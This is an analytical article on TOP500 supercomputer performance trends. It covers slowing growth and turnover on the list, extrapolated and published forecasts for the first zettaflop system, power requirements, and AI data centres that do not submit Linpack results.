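According to The Next Platform, all three curves had fallen behind Moore's law by June 2019. The aggregate stood at 1.56 exaflops, compared with about 4 on the publication's trend line. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the trend line rises faster than Moore's law. It takes the top system from nearly 500 petaflops in June 2019 to an exaflop in September 2020, a growth factor of at least 1.7 a year, while the editors use 1.59 for Moore's law.

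Growth in the entry level has since slowed much more. The entry level rose from 716 teraflops in June 2018 to 2.857 petaflops in November 2026, a factor of 1.18 a year. If it had kept growing at the 1.55 a year that the editors measured in 2015, it would now be about ten times higher. The aggregate has grown by a factor of 1.39 a year over the same period, helped by a few very large machines.

Strohmaier noted in 2018 that performance was becoming concentrated at the top of the list, and measured this by how many of the fastest systems it takes to reach half of the list's total performance. In November 2026 it takes ten, which together have slightly more computing power than the other 490. LineShine is about 770 times as fast as the 500th system, whereas the fastest machine in June 1993 was about 140 times as fast as the slowest.

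Owners also keep their machines longer. Until about 2012, each new edition replaced about 190 of the 500 systems, enough to renew the whole list in about 16 months. The average age of a system rose from 7.6 months in 2008 to more than 15 in 2013. The November 2025 list had 45 new machines, according to The Next Platform (2025), and the November 2026 list has 27, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". At that pace, renewing the whole list would take more than nine years.

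Low turnover directly holds back the entry level, because the performance needed for 500th place rises only when new or upgraded machines push older ones off the list. In the six months to November 2026, the entry level rose by 7.3 percent and the list's aggregate performance rose by 4.4 percent to 19.57 exaflops, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews (2026). About two fifths of the aggregate increase came from one new system, the 343-petaflop HANGANG at the South Korean institute KISTI.

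AI may be part of the reason. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low to AI data centres taking the new hardware. The organisers' comments are more cautious. The Russian publisher Open Systems (2026) reports that they noted a shift towards AI "factories", and from record-breaking machines towards systems that serve many users and tasks. That is a change in what people build, and it does not imply that laboratories cannot get chips.

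AI could also lower the count of new systems without slowing construction, if owners do not enter their new machines. The Next Platform pointed out in 2025 that some large centres run Linpack while testing a new system but never submit the result. A drop in the count could therefore come from a shortage of chips or from owners submitting fewer results. Either way, AI demand cannot have started the decline, because by 2018 Strohmaier was already reporting that owners kept their systems about twice as long as before.

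## What the same method says about zettascale

A zettaflop is 455 times the speed of LineShine. Frontier reached an exaflop in June 2022, so the 11-year rule predicts a zettaflop in 2033, but meeting that date would now require enormously faster growth. The projected delay depends on the years used to measure growth.

### Four dates from one list

The dates in this table are original calculations, not published forecasts. Each row takes the growth factor from the No. 1 system's score on an earlier list to LineShine's 2.198 exaflops in June 2026, then extrapolates it using the formula implied by the editors' trend lines.

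| Starting list | No. 1 score at the start | Growth factor per year | First zettaflop system |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | about 60 gigaflops | 1.70 | early 2038 |
| June 2008 (Roadrunner) | 1.026 petaflops | 1.53 | late 2040 |
| June 2013 (Tianhe-2) | 33.9 petaflops | 1.38 | about 2045 |
| June 2022 (Frontier) | 1.102 exaflops | 1.19 | about 2062 |

All four lines pass through the same point in 2026, so only their slopes differ. The remaining time in years is ln 455 divided by ln g, and ln g approaches zero as the growth factor g approaches 1. Lowering g from 1.70 to 1.60 therefore adds only a year and a half to the wait, while lowering it from 1.19 to 1.09 adds 36 years.

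Short periods also give unreliable slopes, because the No. 1 curve rises in steps. Frontier was two and a half times as fast as its predecessor, and the last row starts just after that jump. If the period starts one edition earlier, with Fugaku on top at 442 petaflops, g becomes 1.42 and the date moves from 2062 to about 2044. If it ends one edition later, in November 2026, when LineShine's score was unchanged, the date moves to 2066. The 2013 row is more stable, and starting it from Titan in November 2012 instead gives late 2043.

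The 1993 row has the opposite weakness, because it averages the fast growth before 2008 with the slow growth since, as Meuer and Gietl's 2012 projection did. The 2008 and 2013 rows are the most defensible, and they put the first zettaflop system in the 2040s.

### The published forecasts

Most published dates are earlier. In *Moving from exascale to zettascale computing* (2018), Liao, Lu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology forecast a zettaflop by the end of 2035. They started from the TOP500 curves, where they saw the No. 1 system's growth slow around 2013. They expected 2 to 3 exaflops by 2025 and 50 to 80 by 2030. Their zettaflop is a theoretical peak in 64-bit arithmetic, so a matching Linpack score would come later.

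The figure for 2025 was right. El Capitan, which led the list that year, has a peak of 2.82 exaflops. But peak performance grew by a factor of only about 1.46 a year between Summit, which had a peak of 200 petaflops in 2018, and El Capitan. The next stage of the forecast requires a factor of about 1.9 a year for five years, and the last stage 1.7 to 1.8. The forecast therefore follows the slower trend until 2025 and then returns to roughly the pre-2008 rate.

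Liao and colleagues expected new technology to bring about this acceleration. They thought silicon transistors might stop shrinking after three or four more generations, and that specialised devices, perhaps including quantum and optical ones, would take over part of the work. Their 2035 date therefore depends on a technology roadmap as much as on a trend. The acceleration has not begun so far, since LineShine's peak of 2.74 exaflops is slightly below El Capitan's.

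Feldman (2018) discussed this forecast on the TOP500 website in *Supercomputing Is Heading Toward an Existential Crisis*. He noted that the flattening curve had pushed such milestones back by years. More fundamentally, he doubted that a 64-bit zettaflop would still mean much by 2035, because machine learning needs much less precision and might replace many simulations by then.

Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip maker AMD, also projected a zettaflop machine in about 2035. According to The Next Platform, she told a chip-design conference in 2023 that supercomputers had doubled their performance every 1.2 years and their energy efficiency every 2.2 years. If both trends continued, the machine would use 500 megawatts. Su called this impractical and used the projection mainly to argue that efficiency had to improve faster.

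The performance trend has already failed. Doubling every 1.2 years from Frontier's debut would have put the top system at 11 exaflops in June 2026, five times LineShine's speed.

Intel set a much earlier date, announcing in October 2021 that it had "challenged itself to make it to zetta in five years", by 2027. Raja Koduri, who ran its accelerated computing group, soon allowed slightly more time, and ServeTheHome's *Raja's Chip Notes Lay Out Intel's Path to Zettascale* gave the target as 2027 to 2028. A thousandfold gain in five years requires performance to quadruple every year, a rate the top of the list has never sustained.

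This was an engineering target, with at least a stated calculation behind it. Cutress (2022), in *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri*, got Koduri to confirm that it meant one machine doing one zettaflop in 64-bit arithmetic. Koduri's plan multiplied four gains:

- 16 times from chip and system architecture
- 5 times from the manufacturing process
- 3 times from moving data more efficiently
- 2 times from power delivery and cooling

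Multiplied together, these gains come to 480. Aurora was supposed to exceed 2 exaflops, so a machine 480 times faster would come close to a zettaflop. But 2 exaflops is roughly Aurora's peak, and its Linpack score is 1.012 exaflops. Even if Intel had achieved all four gains, the new machine's Linpack score would have been about half a zettaflop.

Cutress also noted that the TOP500's own charts pointed to only about 10 exaflops in 2027. Koduri replied that improving existing designs might give a factor of 10, or 20 to 30 with every available technology, and that the rest would require redesigning the whole system. The target was also partly marketing. Koduri had been asking for a thousandfold gain in performance per watt before the initiative had a name, and described "zettascale" as "kind of a nice numerical way to say it".

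Intel did not build the chips it had planned as steps towards zettascale. Tom's Hardware's *Intel HPC Roadmap* listed two of them, Falcon Shores and Rialto Bridge, which was to run applications up to 30 percent faster than its predecessor. Intel cancelled both, Falcon Shores in January 2025, according to Fortune's *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025). With a year to go, the fastest machine on the list is still 455 times too slow for Intel's target. Even reaching the 10 exaflops on the TOP500's charts by the end of 2027 would take more than a fourfold increase.

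### How much power a zettaflop needs

The most efficient system on the June 2026 list is KAIROS, a small French machine that achieves 73.28 gigaflops per watt, according to TOP500. A zettaflop machine with that efficiency would use 13.6 gigawatts. Large machines are usually somewhat less efficient than small ones built from the same parts. At LineShine's efficiency, a zettaflop machine would use 19.2 gigawatts. For comparison, AMD's *Advancing Efficiency* (2023) puts the output of a nuclear power plant at about 1 gigawatt.

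Efficiency will improve before anyone builds such a machine, but past rates of improvement vary widely. AMD's trend of doubling every 2.2 years means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.37 a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives a factor of 1.31 a year for the most efficient TOP500 systems between 2013 and 2023. The best efficiency in June 2018 was 18.4 gigaflops per watt, according to Liao and colleagues, and from then to KAIROS it grew by a factor of only 1.19 a year.

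If efficiency grows by a factor of h each year, a zettaflop machine built t years after June 2026 needs 13,646 / hᵗ megawatts. The table applies this formula to the three earlier dates from the trend lines.

| Efficiency growth per year | Early 2038 | Late 2040 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 (best system, 2018 to 2026) | 1,840 MW | 1,140 MW | 510 MW |
| 1.31 (best system, 2013 to 2023) | 600 MW | 280 MW | 80 MW |
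| 1.37 (AMD's trend) | 350 MW | 150 MW | 33 MW |

The lowest rate fits recent experience best and may still be too high. The best system of 2023 reached 65 gigaflops per watt, and the record has risen only about 13 percent in the three years since. If efficiency had kept doubling every 2.2 years from Frontier's 52 gigaflops per watt in 2022, it would have passed 180 by June 2026.

Liao and colleagues set a target of a zettaflop at 100 megawatts, or 10,000 gigaflops per watt, as does AMD's roadmap. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.19 a year, the most efficient system would get there in late 2054. AMD is counting on better manufacturing, chip design and packaging, and on "AI-driven algorithms". Under Linpack's rules, a machine gets no credit for doing less arithmetic, so some of the savings might help users without raising its position on the list.

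If the top machine never used more than LineShine's 42 megawatts, its speed could grow only as fast as its efficiency. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.19 a year, the top machine would reach a zettaflop in about 2062. To get there much sooner at that rate of improvement, a laboratory would have to pay for a much larger power supply.

### Zettaflops in AI data centres

Companies that train AI models already pay for power on this scale. xAI's Colossus supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan. These estimates come from Pilz and colleagues, some of whom work at the research group Epoch AI, who assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025.

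To qualify, a system had to contain chips suited to AI, be on a single campus, and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The researchers found candidates through automated web searches, company announcements and the TOP500 itself, then checked each one by hand. If an owner had not published a system's power use, the researchers estimated it from the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) multiplies the rated power per chip by the number of chips, then by 1.82 to account for other equipment, and then by a further factor for cooling and electrical losses.

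They then fitted an exponential trend to 57 systems that had been among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Power use doubled every year, while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34. AI machines became more efficient at much the same rate as the best TOP500 systems had, and most of their faster growth came from owners buying more chips and electricity.

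Pilz and colleagues contrast the 2.5 with an annual growth factor of 1.45, taken from another study, for the No. 1 system on the TOP500 between 1994 and 2023. That figure is too low, since the list's own scores give about 1.7 for the same period. But the top score grew by a factor of only 1.52 a year from November 2019 to November 2025, so the contrast holds for the years their data cover.

The dataset's main weakness is its coverage, which the researchers estimate at 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments publish more than companies do, and one large missing machine could change the record. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a newer database, built from satellite images and permits, that covers an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing across 86 sites.

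Growth at the largest sites has been even faster in this newer data. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year. That trend is fitted to only ten records set over less than two years, so it deserves the same suspicion as the 2022 row in the table of TOP500 trends.

An AI data centre has probably reached a zettaflop, if the measure is peak speed in 16-bit operations. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, so a million H100s make a zettaflop. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading AI supercomputer would reach this level by June 2027. In May 2026 the largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had computing capacity equivalent to 760,000 H100s, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. By November Epoch AI described Colossus 2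 as the world's largest AI data centre.

Such figures cannot confirm or refute the TOP500 forecast, because they add up the theoretical peaks of all the chips on a site and count low-precision operations. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, has an 8-bit peak of about 29 exaflops, 52 times its Linpack score of 0.561 exaflops. At the same ratio, a cluster with an 8-bit peak of one zettaflop would score about 19 exaflops on Linpack. The highest measured mixed-precision result, El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops in the HPL-MxP ranking, is also far below a zettaflop.

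The same caution applies to clusters that cloud companies advertise as "zettascale", and to Japan's plans for FugakuNEXT. RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, has chosen Nvidia to supply accelerators for this successor, The Next Platform reported in August 2025. The zettascale goal for FugakuNEXT is for AI calculations with low-precision numbers, so the machine could meet it and still fall far short of a zettaflop on the TOP500.

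### What the list misses

But the AI machines are a problem for the TOP500 trend, because many of them could run Linpack very fast and their owners do not submit results. Eagle is the only cloud company's machine in the top ten, yet five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Open Systems. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies do not submit results because a Linpack run takes up a machine and engineers that could be earning money, and because competitors could work out the machine's size from a published score.

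By a rough calculation, adding one missing machine, Colossus, to the list would move the trend line's date for a zettaflop from 2045 to late 2035. Eagle's 8-bit peak implies that it has about 14,500 H100s, so each chip contributes nearly 39 teraflops to its Linpack score. In March 2025 Colossus had 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and closely related H200s. At Eagle's speed per chip, it would have scored about 7.7 exaflops, more than four times El Capitan's score. Including that score would raise the growth factor since Tianhe-2 from 1.38 a year to 1.59.

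This estimate is generous, because a machine 14 times the size of Eagle would probably lose some speed per chip. The faster trend also may not last. Chip makers have improved short-number arithmetic much faster than 64-bit arithmetic, so new AI data centres may add less and less Linpack speed per dollar.
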